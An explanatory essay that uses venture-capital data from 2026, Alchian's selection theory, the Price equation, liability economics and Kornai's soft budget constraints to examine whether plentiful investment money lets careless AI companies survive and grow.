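# How Abundant Investment Capital Weakens Selection Against Risky AI Practices

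## How AI ventures are funded and when capital is abundant

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for part ownership. It has financed many of the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, which developed ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which developed Claude. Investors normally fund the ventures that look best and stop funding those that disappoint. When they have more money than good ventures to fund, they may become less selective, and companies that build or release AI carelessly may last longer or grow faster than they otherwise would.

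That possibility involves the risk that investors lose their money and the risk that other people are harmed. One is often present without the other. For example, a startup with a hopeless business plan but a harmless product puts only its backers' money at risk, and a very profitable product can still injure its users. "Risky practice" here means a way of building or releasing AI that raises the chance of harm to users or third parties, regardless of how it affects investors' money.

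### How a startup lives on investors' money

A startup usually spends money well before it has much to sell. It pays engineers and, in AI, buys large amounts of computing power, and its revenue from customers may not cover these costs for years. Investors make up the difference. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) explains that most venture capital firms invest on behalf of others. Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and university endowments commit money to a fund as "limited partners", and the firm's managers choose the startups. The fund has a fixed life of ten years. Its managers typically call in the money over three to five years and return the proceeds when they "exit", by selling a startup to another company or listing its shares on a stock market in an initial public offering (IPO). Successful exits usually come seven to ten years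 after the investment.

Investors usually fund a startup in rounds, beginning with a seed round and continuing through Series A, B, C and so on, a practice known as staged financing. Janeway and colleagues compare it to a sequence of experiments, in which each round pays for learning something about the product or its market, and investors can stop if the results are bad. Because investors tend to specialise in different stages, the first backers rely on others to fund later rounds, often before the company covers its own costs. A healthy startup can therefore run out of money because investors refuse to fund its next round simply because they expect nobody to fund the one after.

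Each round also sets a valuation, the price of the whole company implied by the price of the new shares. According to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly count by the data firm PitchBook and the trade association of US venture investors, Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026 at a "pre-money" valuation of $900 billion, or $965 billion with the new money included. Three months earlier the valuation had been $350 billion. Such figures need some care because investors had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, and the published valuation is usually the highest price in the round, which not every investor pays. Janeway and colleagues cite an analysis of 135 "unicorns" (private companies with valuations above $1 billion) that put their reported valuations nearly 50% above fair value.

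Investors accept years of losses because a few venture investments can return enough to cover the rest. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) cites research in which about half of venture-backed startups returned nothing at exit, and other research in which 10% of investments produced 85% of the returns. Its example is Google, in which the venture firm Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in 1999. Sequoia's stake was worth $4 billion when it sold in 2005, 320 times the cost. Had Sequoia put the same sum into each of 99 other startups and lost all of it, it would still have more than tripled its money. Heavy losses are therefore normal, and an outsider often cannot tell a company that is spending to reach a large market from one that investors are merely keeping alive.

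### The argument in four premises

Suppose a company releases a medical chatbot without testing the advice it gives. The hypothesis that abundant capital favours such a company rests on four premises.

1. Careless practice would normally cost a venture something. Hospitals cancel contracts, injured users sue, or investors decline the next round.
2. Surplus money covers or postpones that cost. The company pays the settlement out of its last round and raises another.
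3. Surplus money hides the warning signs. Investors' money keeps the user count and the valuation rising, so the harm does not show up in the numbers that managers and backers watch.
4. Surplus money rewards speed, and speed trades off against care. The company that launches first attracts the next large round, and a rival that spent six months on testing does not.

The other premises depend on the first, because if careless companies go unpenalised even when money is scarce, surplus money has no penalty to soften. Selection is the process by which a practice spreads or dies out as the firms that use it do better or worse than the rest. The second and third premises can only weaken selection, so that careless firms still lose ground, but more slowly. Something must reward carelessness, or whatever comes with it, for selection to reverse and careless firms to gain ground. Only the fourth premise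 provides such a reward.

Any of these four claims could be false. The following sections test each one, along with the rival view that more funding makes companies safer. For example, a company with two months of cash may have to release a product that it could delay if it had two years of cash.

### Telling abundant capital from good opportunities

Capital is abundant when investors supply more of it than the available opportunities alone would attract. The signs are that investors pay higher prices and offer easier terms for the same kind of company. A large total invested is not enough to show abundance, because a real technical advance also attracts money and raises prices.

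A startup's price can rise because money is plentiful or because its prospects have improved, and the price alone doesn't show which. Suppose investors expect a startup to be worth $1 billion in eight years, and their required return, the lowest expected return at which they will invest, is 25% a year. They will pay up to $1 billion divided by 1.25 to the eighth power, or about $168 million. If money becomes plentiful and they accept 20%, the price rises to about $233 million, although nothing about the startup has changed. Good news that raised its expected value to $1.39 billion would have produced the same price at the old required return.

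Economists address this problem by looking for changes in the supply of capital that have nothing to do with startups. Janeway and colleagues describe several. In 1979 the US government clarified a rule on prudent investment, and pension funds began to invest in venture capital. Limited partners also tend to commit more after high returns, though those returns come from investments made seven to ten years earlier and are weak evidence about the startups now asking for money. Portfolio targets can also change the supply. If a pension fund wants 15% of its assets in venture capital and its publicly traded shares fall, its venture holdings may exceed that target, and it may cut new commitments even though the startups are no worse.

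The most useful case involves buyout funds, which buy established companies, largely with borrowed money, and try to run them better. Their opportunities have little to do with new technology. But pension funds and endowments tend to allocate money to "private equity" as a whole, which includes both buyout and venture funds, so when they raise the allocation, both receive more. The amount that buyout funds raise therefore predicts the supply of venture money. Researchers can use it as an instrumental variable by isolating the part of venture investment it predicts and examining what happens to startups when that part grows. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used this method to study what kinds of startups get funded in hot markets. They used the money raised by buyout funds that had closed five to eight quarters earlier, because venture funds need one to three years to invest what they raise.

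The method works only if buyout fundraising has no other connection with the startups' prospects. General optimism could violate that condition by both increasing buyout fundraising and encouraging different kinds of people to found startups. Even so, the method provides much better evidence than a simple correlation between money and prices.

*Money chasing deals?* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) applied the same idea to prices. In a sample of more than 4,000 ventures from 1987 to 1995, a doubling of commitments to venture funds raised startups' valuations by between 7% and 20%. The effect was strongest in the states with the most venture activity. It remained after controlling for firms' characteristics and stock market prices, so surplus money does raise prices by itself. The venture market was far smaller then than it is now, so the direction of the effect is more likely to hold in 2026 than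 its size.

### AI funding in 2026

US startups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA, nearly 30% more than in all of 2025. AI companies raised $355.9 billion of that, or 86%. Five companies raised $195.6 billion of the first quarter's $267.2 billion, according to that quarter's PitchBook-NVCA *Venture Monitor* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, the driverless-car company Waymo and the data company Databricks. OpenAI's round was $122 billion.

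The pace has slowed since. NVCA (2026) puts the third quarter at $98.4 billion in an estimated 5,012 deals. That brings the total through September to $515.8 billion, with 82.7% in AI, about 44% above the previous record for a full year, set in 2021. (PitchBook revises past quarters, so the figures do not add up exactly.)

KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) reports global venture funding of $332.9 billion in the first quarter, a record, and $227.4 billion in the second. KPMG (2026) counts $170.9 billion in the third. KPMG's count of deals fell only from 8,440 to 8,341 between the second and third quarters, so the drop in funding came almost entirely from smaller rounds. AI's share of funding is lower worldwide than in the United States. It was almost two thirds of the global total in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture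 Funding* (2026).

Do these sums amount to abundant capital as defined above? Prices for AI companies are certainly high. The table gives the median pre-money valuations that PitchBook-NVCA recorded in the first half of 2026.

| Round | AI companies | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $83 million | $44 million | 1.9 |
| Series B | $267 million | $134 million | 2.0 |
| Series C | $648 million | $398 million | 1.6 |
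| Series D and later | $4,250 million | $644 million | 6.6 |

But AI companies are a different kind of company from the others, and investors may simply expect more of them. PitchBook-NVCA leans towards that explanation, saying that low interest rates and plentiful money raised valuations across the board in 2021, whereas valuations in 2026 are high mainly because investors expect AI companies to grow fast and capture their markets.

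Some signs point to surplus money. The first-quarter edition reports that managers feel pressure to invest money they have raised for young companies but not yet spent, and that AI startups negotiate much friendlier terms in early rounds than other startups do. Several companies recently listed their shares at prices below their last private round, which suggests that private investors had been paying more than the public would. High expectations and abundant capital probably both contribute, but nobody has used anything like the buyout method to measure how much each matters in this boom.

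A developer of large AI models may raise tens of billions of dollars and still have little money to spare. These companies spend heavily on computing and may already have committed most of what they raise.

### Whose money it is

Headline totals for AI funding often combine several kinds of money from investors with different aims. Venture funds supply less of it than the term "venture capital" suggests. US funds raised $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and three firms (Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund) took 48% of that. The annual total was $166.7 billion in 2021 and $222.4 billion in 2022, then fell to $74.9 billion in 2025. Gompers and Lerner measure the supply of capital by commitments to venture funds, and by that measure capital became scarcer while AI valuations rose sharply. This is partly because managers are still investing what they raised in 2022. Money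 from outside the funds must explain more of it, because startups took in more than five times what the funds raised.

Corporations supply some of the capital, including a few that also sell the startups chips and computing. Corporations joined only 21.1% of deals in the first half of 2026, but those deals accounted for 82.6% of the money invested. "Crossover" investors, such as hedge funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds, joined rounds worth $325.1 billion. PitchBook-NVCA credits a round's full value to every type of investor that takes part, so these figures are more than each group invested, and they overlap and cannot be added.

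Venture-backed companies also borrowed $64.7 billion in the half-year, including $20 billion in a single refinancing for the rocket company SpaceX. The deal totals exclude financings that consist only of debt. A lender has a fixed claim and gains little if the borrower grows tenfold, so it has less reason than a shareholder to support a gamble.

AI companies can raise money from the public by listing on the stock market. SpaceX, which had bought xAI in the first quarter, raised $75 billion in its IPO at a valuation of $1.7 trillion. According to PitchBook-NVCA, Anthropic and OpenAI had also filed confidentially for IPOs by July. Shareholders in a listed company can sell on any trading day, while the limited partners of a venture fund may wait ten years to get their money back, so bad news affects listed and venture-backed companies in different ways.

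### Scarcity outside the largest AI companies

Many startups have not shared in the funding boom. Rounds under $100 million received 43.8% of US venture money in 2024, 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. Their share fell because giant rounds increased the total, while the annual pace of funding for smaller rounds stayed roughly level, at about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. An estimated 5,674 companies raised their first round in that half-year, a record pace.

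The shortage affects older companies and those outside AI. Startups outside AI raised about $237 billion in 2021 and about $57 billion in the first half of 2026, less than half the earlier pace. Lenders made 280 loans to venture-backed companies in those six months, compared with 1,119 in all of 2025. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, in a commentary printed with the PitchBook-NVCA figures, notes that companies without a strong AI story or a leading position in their field more often keep the terms of their rounds secret. Such secrecy often accompanies a lower valuation or special protection for investors. Kitson (2026), in *Third quarter venture capital funding falls to lowest level in 10 years*, reports that technology companies in Ireland raised €113.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, 45% less than a year earlier and the lowest third-quarter total in ten years.

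In the same year, some firms can have more money than they can easily use while others are close to running out, so a national investment total doesn't describe either group's situation. Understanding how money affects a company's conduct requires knowing how much that company could raise and on what terms.

The last boom shows how quickly a company's position can change. Many unicorns of 2021 could have gone public or been sold, but they raised more private money instead because it was available, probably at a better price. At the end of 2025, 41% of US unicorns had not raised a round since at least 2022 (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). Investors who want to sell shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 now accept a discount of 59.1% (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*).

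## How markets select against risky practices

The first premise is that careless practice normally harms a venture. That harm makes the practice rarer only if careless firms then fail, grow more slowly or change their ways, or if other firms avoid copying them. Economists have studied this process for decades, mostly by asking whether productive firms displace unproductive ones.

### Selection among firms

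*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that markets can sort firms even when nobody running them knows what works. Alchian says firms need not maximise profits, or even try to: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Drivers on the other roads run out of petrol, and soon all the traffic is on the right road, although no driver knew it was the right one. If the petrol were moved to another road, different travellers would get through.

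A startup can fail Alchian's test of profit for years and still survive because investors keep funding it. What investors reward may therefore matter as much as what customers reward. A firm also needs only to outperform its actual rivals to pass the test, so carelessness puts no firm at a disadvantage if all of them are careless.

Selection among firms works through four channels. A careless firm may close (exit), or it may survive but win less business and funding than its careful rivals (unequal growth). Other firms may copy those that seem to be succeeding (imitation), and a firm may correct its own practice after a bad experience (learning). Alchian expected imitation to be common, because managers facing uncertainty can't tell which action will be profitable, and copying others spares them blame if the action fails. But imitators can copy the wrong thing. If a successful company skipped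 its safety tests, rivals may conclude that skipping them helped.

### The Price equation and a worked example

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 for use in evolutionary biology, gives the size of the change. Andersen, in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, recommends it as a basic tool for studying firms. Its short form is:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / mean w

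Here z is the trait of interest, equal to 1 for a careless firm and 0 for a careful one, so average z is the careless firms' share of the industry. Fitness is w, which for a firm can be its size at the end of the year divided by its size at the start, or zero if it closed. Mean w is the average of w over all firms. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is negative when careless firms do worse than careful ones and positive when they do better.

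Suppose an industry has 100 firms of equal size, half of them careless. Over a year, 90% of the careful firms and 70% of the careless ones survive, and no survivor grows. That leaves 45 careful firms and 35 careless ones, so the careless share falls from 50% to 43.75%. In the equation, mean w is 0.8 and the covariance is −0.05, which gives the same change of −0.0625. The table compares this case with two others, and all the figures are invented.

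| Case | Careful firms | Careless firms | Mean w | Cov(w, z) | Careless share after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue money | 90% survive | 70% survive | 0.80 | −0.050 | 43.75% |
| Rescue money | 97% survive | 93% survive | 0.95 | −0.010 | 48.9% |
| Rescue money and unequal growth | 97% survive and grow by 20% | 93% survive and grow by 50% | 1.28 | +0.058 | 54.5% |

In the second case, rescue money weakens selection, so the careless share falls by about one percentage point instead of six. In the third case, selection reverses even though careless firms still fail more often than careful ones, so anyone who only counted failures would miss the reversal. Careless firms are still a minority of the survivors, but they do more than half of the industry's business, and harm probably depends on how many people use a product. The reversal comes entirely from careless survivors growing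 faster than careful ones. If all the survivors had grown by the same percentage, the careless share would have stayed at 48.9%.

Growth may matter most in a young market. Andersen notes that selection favours members of a population that exploit opportunities quickly while there is plenty of room to expand, and those finely tuned to survive once the environment is crowded.

The short form leaves out firms that change their practice. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the full version, which adds a second term, the average of w times each firm's change in z, divided by mean w. This term covers learning and imitation, and it can be large. If 7 of the 35 careless survivors in the first case began testing their products, the careless share would fall to 35% instead of 43.75%. Imitation can also raise the careless share. If a tenth of the careful survivors in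 the second case stopped testing to keep up with their rivals, the share would rise to about 54%, with no difference in growth.

The equation is an accounting identity, so it is always true but doesn't explain why careless firms do better or worse. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe warn that a firm's characteristics interact and that models of a single trait can mislead. If careless firms are also the fastest to launch, they may outgrow their rivals because of their speed, and carelessness will then spread too.

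Selection among firms is often weak. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, reviews studies that divide productivity growth into a part due to firms improving and a part due to selection, measured by workers moving to better firms. Most attribute little growth to selection, though one estimate for US manufacturing from 1977 to 1982 was 85%. Holm applied the Price equation to Danish data for 1992 to 2010 and found tentative signs that selection is stronger at the bottom of the business cycle. This fits the idea that plentiful resources let weaker firms last, but another study in the review found much the same result whichever period it used. None of this work measured carelessness, but selection against it is probably weaker, because productivity affects profit directly and carelessness often doesn't.

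### What turns harm into a cost

The harm a firm does to other people is an externality, a cost missing from the firm's own accounts, until customers, courts, insurers, regulators or staff make the firm pay for it.

Customers react fastest when they are the ones harmed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market pressure does much more to address accidents that hurt a firm's customers than accidents that hurt third parties. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.) His example is chatbots making things up. These errors are frequent, and customers notice them. They also slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work such as finance, so even without court intervention, a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals.

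Market pressure against risky practices depends on who the customer is. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expects governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers. A hospital buying a medical chatbot can demand test results, while someone using one at home usually can't judge the risk. A product may also harm people who never chose it. When a developer uses a powerful model only inside the company, no outside customer can object. Customers are therefore a fairly strong check on visible faults in products sold to businesses, but a weak one on most other risks.

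Reputational damage selects against carelessness only when careless firms lose a larger proportion of their business than careful ones. This makes it a less reliable penalty than it seems, because AI companies share a reputation. Trout compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in the US, and argues that such a disaster could damage the whole AI industry. If careful and careless developers lost the same proportion of their business, the careless developers' market share would not change.

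Lawsuits can make the responsible firm bear the cost, provided that victims can prove what caused their injury. A user who followed dangerous advice may have a record of the conversation. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable when many AI systems from different developers interact to cause harm, because nobody could untangle the causes. The law is also unsettled, and CNAS urges legislators to clarify in advance who is liable for AI incidents instead of leaving courts to decide case by case. Experience with other products is mixed, and some of the research Trout reviews finds that greater liability had little or no effect on safety. In 2026, firms face a real but unpredictable threat of lawsuits over injuries to identifiable people, and a small one over harm spread across many victims and causes.

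Insurers could make carelessness costly before any harm occurs by charging careless firms higher premiums or refusing to cover them. Refusal would cost a developer sales, since business customers rarely sign with one that has no general liability and cyber insurance. According to Trout, brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, including those from false answers and copyright violations. But insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies as losses mount. At the end of 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, was preparing to introduce generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

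A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless developers alike, so neither can get a better price by improving. Because it leaves developers to pay for their own accidents, it may still encourage those with money to be careful. Disasters are covered even less. Trout expects almost every existing policy to exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and to limit what the insurer pays on a single claim. In 2026 insurers do little to separate careful developers from careless ones, though they could become strong private regulators of AI.

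Regulators can act before anyone is hurt, but the fines in one of the main US state laws are small. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A developer at the $500 million threshold takes in that much in about 17 hours. OpenAI, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, does so in about ten minutes (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, December 2026). Because the maximum fine is fixed, it matters less as a company grows. The duty to report may have more effect than the fine, since customers and investors can react only to incidents they hear about.

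Staff have considerable power over AI companies. Much of a young AI company's value lies in its people, and California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in order to get Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive after the board removed him. The episode is evidence that staff have power, but not that they would use it against careless practices. The employees most worried about safety may also be the first to leave, which can make a careless company more careless without shrinking it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, which should make it easier for staff to raise concerns without resigning.

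### Harm larger than the firm

A firm can't pay out more than it has, however large the harm it causes. Lawyers call someone who can't pay a court judgment in full "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how this limit affects behaviour before an accident happens. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on safety.

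In Shavell's model, a firm with assets y spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that causes harm L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for any accident it causes. If it cares only about its average result and its assets are smaller than the harm, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. The larger the gap between L and y, the less care it takes.

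Suppose a $20 million safety programme would cut the annual chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The programme prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a developer with $1 billion in assets can lose only that much, so the programme reduces its own expected loss by just $5 million, and it would rather take the risk. The programme pays for itself only if the developer has at least $4 billion to lose.

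The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing for an accident. Buying the programme would then remove the developer's whole expected liability instead of half, so it would be worthwhile for a developer with $2 billion in assets, though still not for one with $1 billion.

Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy insurance, so insurance alone doesn't solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell shows that this improves care only if insurers can observe how careful each firm is. If they can't, a fully insured firm may take less care than before. Shavell (2005) also examined requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets to do business. Another remedy is to extend liability to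 people who control the firm and have their own assets. That could include large investors, who normally lose no more than they put in.

Research on environmental accidents supports the theory. Trout cites studies that found strong evidence of judgment-proof behaviour. Trout also cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower in which compulsory insurance improved the results.

Shavell's model gives a reason to doubt the hypothesis about abundant capital. A firm that has raised more money has more to lose, so liability should deter it better. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion in damages, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought that many startups would go bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might manage to pay, but only by persuading investors to put in more. Both have since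 raised far more than $20 billion in single rounds. Abundant capital has therefore made the largest startups less judgment-proof, to the extent that they haven't already committed the money to computing. Smaller developers remain exposed, and a large enough disaster could still exceed any company's assets.

Trout also doubts that limited assets explain much of how the leading developers behave. He guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. The basic model counts only current assets, but the owners of a valuable company also stand to lose its future profits. Trout considers the race for market share a more serious problem.

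### Whether there is any selection to weaken

The first premise may be false for AI. If so, weak law and uninformed customers, rather than abundant capital, would explain careless practice. The small fines and gaps in insurance support this objection.

Markets select against risky practices more effectively when the resulting harms happen often and are easy to trace. A business customer that keeps getting wrong answers can switch suppliers within months, which reduces the developer's revenue. Developers that fix such faults gain an advantage over those that don't. Investors' money could weaken this selection by replacing the lost revenue.

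Markets select only weakly against practices that cause rare disasters, even when a disaster bankrupts the firm responsible, which is the most severe penalty a market can impose. Suppose each careless developer has a 0.5% chance a year of causing a catastrophe that puts it out of business, and each careful one has a 0.1% chance. If careless developers start with half the industry, their share falls to 49.9% after one year and to about 49% after ten. If they grew just over 0.4% faster each year than careful developers, their share would grow instead.

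About 95% of the careless developers in this example would also get through ten years without a catastrophe. Their rivals would see a decade of success and might copy them. Alchian describes a thought experiment by the French mathematician Émile Borel that shows how little a long record can prove. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, luck alone would leave about a hundred pairs still playing.

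Selection against frequent faults might still reduce the risk of rare disasters if the same firms are careless about both. A company that tests its chatbot for wrong answers may also be more likely to test whether it helps people make weapons. Trout is sceptical because testing for wrong answers improves the product, while testing for dangerous uses seldom wins customers. He points to reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the examples of such research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which suggests that they considered work on catastrophic risks the most neglected. Because the survey measured opinions, it is only indirect evidence of what companies do.

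The first premise therefore holds for some harms and largely fails for others, which limits how much rescue money and hidden warning signs can explain. They can keep a company with a visibly faulty product in business, but they can't do much to weaken selection against catastrophic risks, because that selection was already very weak. The fourth premise depends less on the first, because a reward for speed can help careless firms whether or not the market also penalizes them. A smaller reward is enough to reverse selection where the penalty is weaker, and the penalty is weakest for the risks that could do the most harm.

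## Soft budget constraints and the rescue of failing ventures

The second premise is that surplus money covers or postpones the cost of careless practice. Economists have a theory of how firms behave when they expect someone else to cover their losses, though they developed it to explain socialist factories.

### Kornai's idea

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state-owned firms in socialist countries could lose money year after year without closing, because the state covered their losses with subsidies, credit and price supports. Managers knew the state would do this, so they paid little attention to profit. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. According to *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* (Guriev, 2017), he introduced the term in lectures at Stockholm University in 1976. He published an article on it in 1980.

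A firm's budget constraint is hard if the firm has to shrink or close when its losses persist. Kornai, Maskin and Roland, in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003), call it soft when another organisation stands ready to cover all or part of the deficit. They add that the soft budget constraint problem arises only if the firm can expect the rescue and behaves differently as a result.

Several kinds of financial support don't by themselves make a budget constraint soft. If a government pays a chip factory a fixed subsidy of $1 billion, the factory keeps every dollar it saves and gets nothing more if it overspends. A company with $10 billion in the bank loses its own money when it makes a mistake. An investor who agrees at the start to a plan with eight years of losses creates a soft constraint only if they will also keep paying after the plan has failed.

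Market economies have soft budget constraints too. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) gives the US government's bailout of savings and loan associations as an example. But private rescuers can run out of money much sooner than a state. Guriev notes that in a market economy the losses eventually bankrupt the borrower or its creditors, as happened when American subprime mortgages went bad, whereas in the Soviet Union they built up until the whole state was insolvent.

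### Why investors keep funding a project they regret

A socialist government might save a failing factory to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender who cares only about profit can also end up rescuing a failing project. In the paper's model, an entrepreneur knows from the start whether her project is good or poor, but the lender finds out only after paying for the first period. By then a good project is complete, while a poor one needs a second payment, and the two payments together exceed anything it will return.

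By that time the first payment is already spent, so the lender compares only the second payment with what finishing the project will bring in, and may find that finishing is worth the second payment. Entrepreneurs with poor projects can foresee that the lender will not want to carry out a threat to walk away, so the threat doesn't deter them from applying.

Suppose an investor puts $100 million into a startup and learns a year later that the project is bad. Stopping recovers $10 million. Another $100 million would yield $130 million a year after that. The project was never worth starting, since it costs $200 million and returns $130 million. Even so, an investor with a required return of r will continue if

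130 / (1 + r) − 100 > 10

which is true whenever r is below about 18%.

| Required return | Value today of $130 million next year | Gain from continuing | Gain from stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $104.0 million | $4.0 million | $10 million | Stop |
| 18.2% | $110.0 million | $10.0 million | $10 million | Either |
| 10% | $118.2 million | $18.2 million | $10 million | Continue |
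| 5% | $123.8 million | $23.8 million | $10 million | Continue |

In this example, cheap capital softens the constraint even though the project hasn't changed and the investor has made no mistake, since continuing at 10% is the right decision once the first $100 million is gone.

The damage comes earlier, when founders decide whether to ask for money. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that an entrepreneur gains from a finished project, through perks or reputation, and loses from an abandoned one. A founder who knows the project is bad will therefore avoid investors who require a 25% return and apply to those who require 10%. The second group may fund every applicant, because they can still profit on average. Suppose four projects in five are good, and a good one turns $100 million into $150 million in a year. In present value, these investors gain about $36 million on each good project and lose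 about $83 million on each bad one, for an average gain of about $12 million per project.

A boom can also make investors less lenient. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Berglöf and Roland in which a bank can either rescue an old project or finance a new one. If the new projects are good enough, the bank lets the old one fail even though a rescue would have been profitable. A boom can therefore harden budget constraints if it comes from better opportunities, whereas a boom that comes from surplus money softens them. The AI boom of 2026 probably comes from both, so the rise in funding alone doesn't show that failing companies can expect rescue.

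### What makes a refusal credible

Staged financing lets investors stop at every round but doesn't guarantee that they will. The investor in the example could have stopped after the first $100 million but, at a required return of 10%, chose to continue.

Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the threat to stop funding a project becomes credible when the first lender can't afford the second payment and the entrepreneur has to find another lender. In a simple example that ignores interest, a bad project needs a second $100 million, after which it sells for either $250 million or nothing. The first investor can raise the chance of a sale to p by supervising the company, at a cost of 150p² million dollars. An investor who will keep all the proceeds chooses a p of about 83%. That leaves about $104 million on average after the cost of supervision, just enough to justify the second payment.

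Now suppose a second investor has to provide the money and can't see how well the first one supervises. If the second investor assumes an 83% chance of a sale, it will ask for $120 million of the $250 million. That leaves the first investor with $130 million and less reason to supervise, so the chance of a sale falls to 43%. The second investor foresees this and asks for more, which weakens supervision further. No share would satisfy the second investor, so the company closes, and a founder who expects this never applies.

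This protection depends on the first investor being unable or unwilling to pay for the second round alone. Abundant capital can remove it, because a fund that has raised several billion dollars can refinance most of its startups without other investors.

Having many investors can help stop bad projects even when all of them are rich. Huang and Xu (1998), in *Financing Mechanisms and R&D Investment*, argue that conflicts among co-investors work as a commitment to stop such projects. Maskin and Xu explain why. A failing startup might be able to recover by selling to hospitals or to consumers, with each of two investors holding private information about which plan is better. If one investor would profit more from the consumer plan when their evidence favours hospitals, and the other would profit more from the hospital plan when their evidence favours consumers, neither has a reason to tell the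 truth. They then can't reliably find the better plan, and choosing at random may be worse than closing the company.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm*, extend this theory to explain why large companies often finance uncertain research jointly with outsiders. Nobody can judge such projects reliably before they start, so the ability to stop bad ones later is especially valuable. They found that pharmaceutical companies with more research alliances invented more of the new drugs that US regulators approved. That fits the theory, but companies with stronger research may also attract more partners.

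Existing investors may keep a company going to avoid admitting a loss. A new investor who sets the price of a funding round can provide a check on this because they have no past decision to defend. But a new investor who requires a 10% return would still invest $100 million to receive $130 million a year later. Outside pricing therefore corrects for pride and flattering accounts better than it corrects for cheap capital. Debt can impose stricter discipline than existing or new investors do. Maskin and Xu review work by Hart and Moore in which long-term debt limits managers' ability to raise new money, provided the company has too many lenders to renegotiate with. A loan from one friendly lender, who can extend it, imposes much less discipline.

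Hard budget constraints can also discourage good long-term projects. Dewatripont and Maskin show that when lenders are small and can't commit to a second round of funding, even capable entrepreneurs choose quick projects with moderate profits over slow ones with high profits. The same economy could instead settle into a better pattern of large lenders and long projects, where the profits from good projects outweigh the losses on poor ones. An AI developer that wants to spend two extra years on a difficult technical problem needs investors who won't leave at the first delay, but those investors may also be slow to leave a bad project.

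### Whether venture investors stop in time

Venture investors abandon many companies, but evidence suggests that they often wait too long. Guler's *Throwing good money after bad?* (2007) combined a qualitative study of how US venture firms make decisions with a statistical analysis of their investments between 1989 and 2004. Firms became less likely to end an investment the more rounds they joined, even though expected returns fell with each round. Guler points to office politics and pressure from co-investors and limited partners as reasons.

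Falling returns don't prove a mistake by themselves, because later rounds are usually less risky and investors accept lower returns on them. But Guler's other work suggests that some firms are bad at ending failing investments. *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (Guler, 2007) reports that venture firms' experience and their distance from the company help explain how they handle unsuccessful investments but not successful ones, so signs of failure appear to be harder to interpret than signs of progress.

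Guler's *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance* provides the most direct evidence on surplus money. Venture firms with more investment experience and less organisational slack (spare resources) seemed better at ending failing investments, and firms that stopped at the right time did better in the long run. This supports the idea that investors with plenty of money are slower to stop. The study compares different firms, though, so it doesn't show that the same firm becomes more lenient in a boom.

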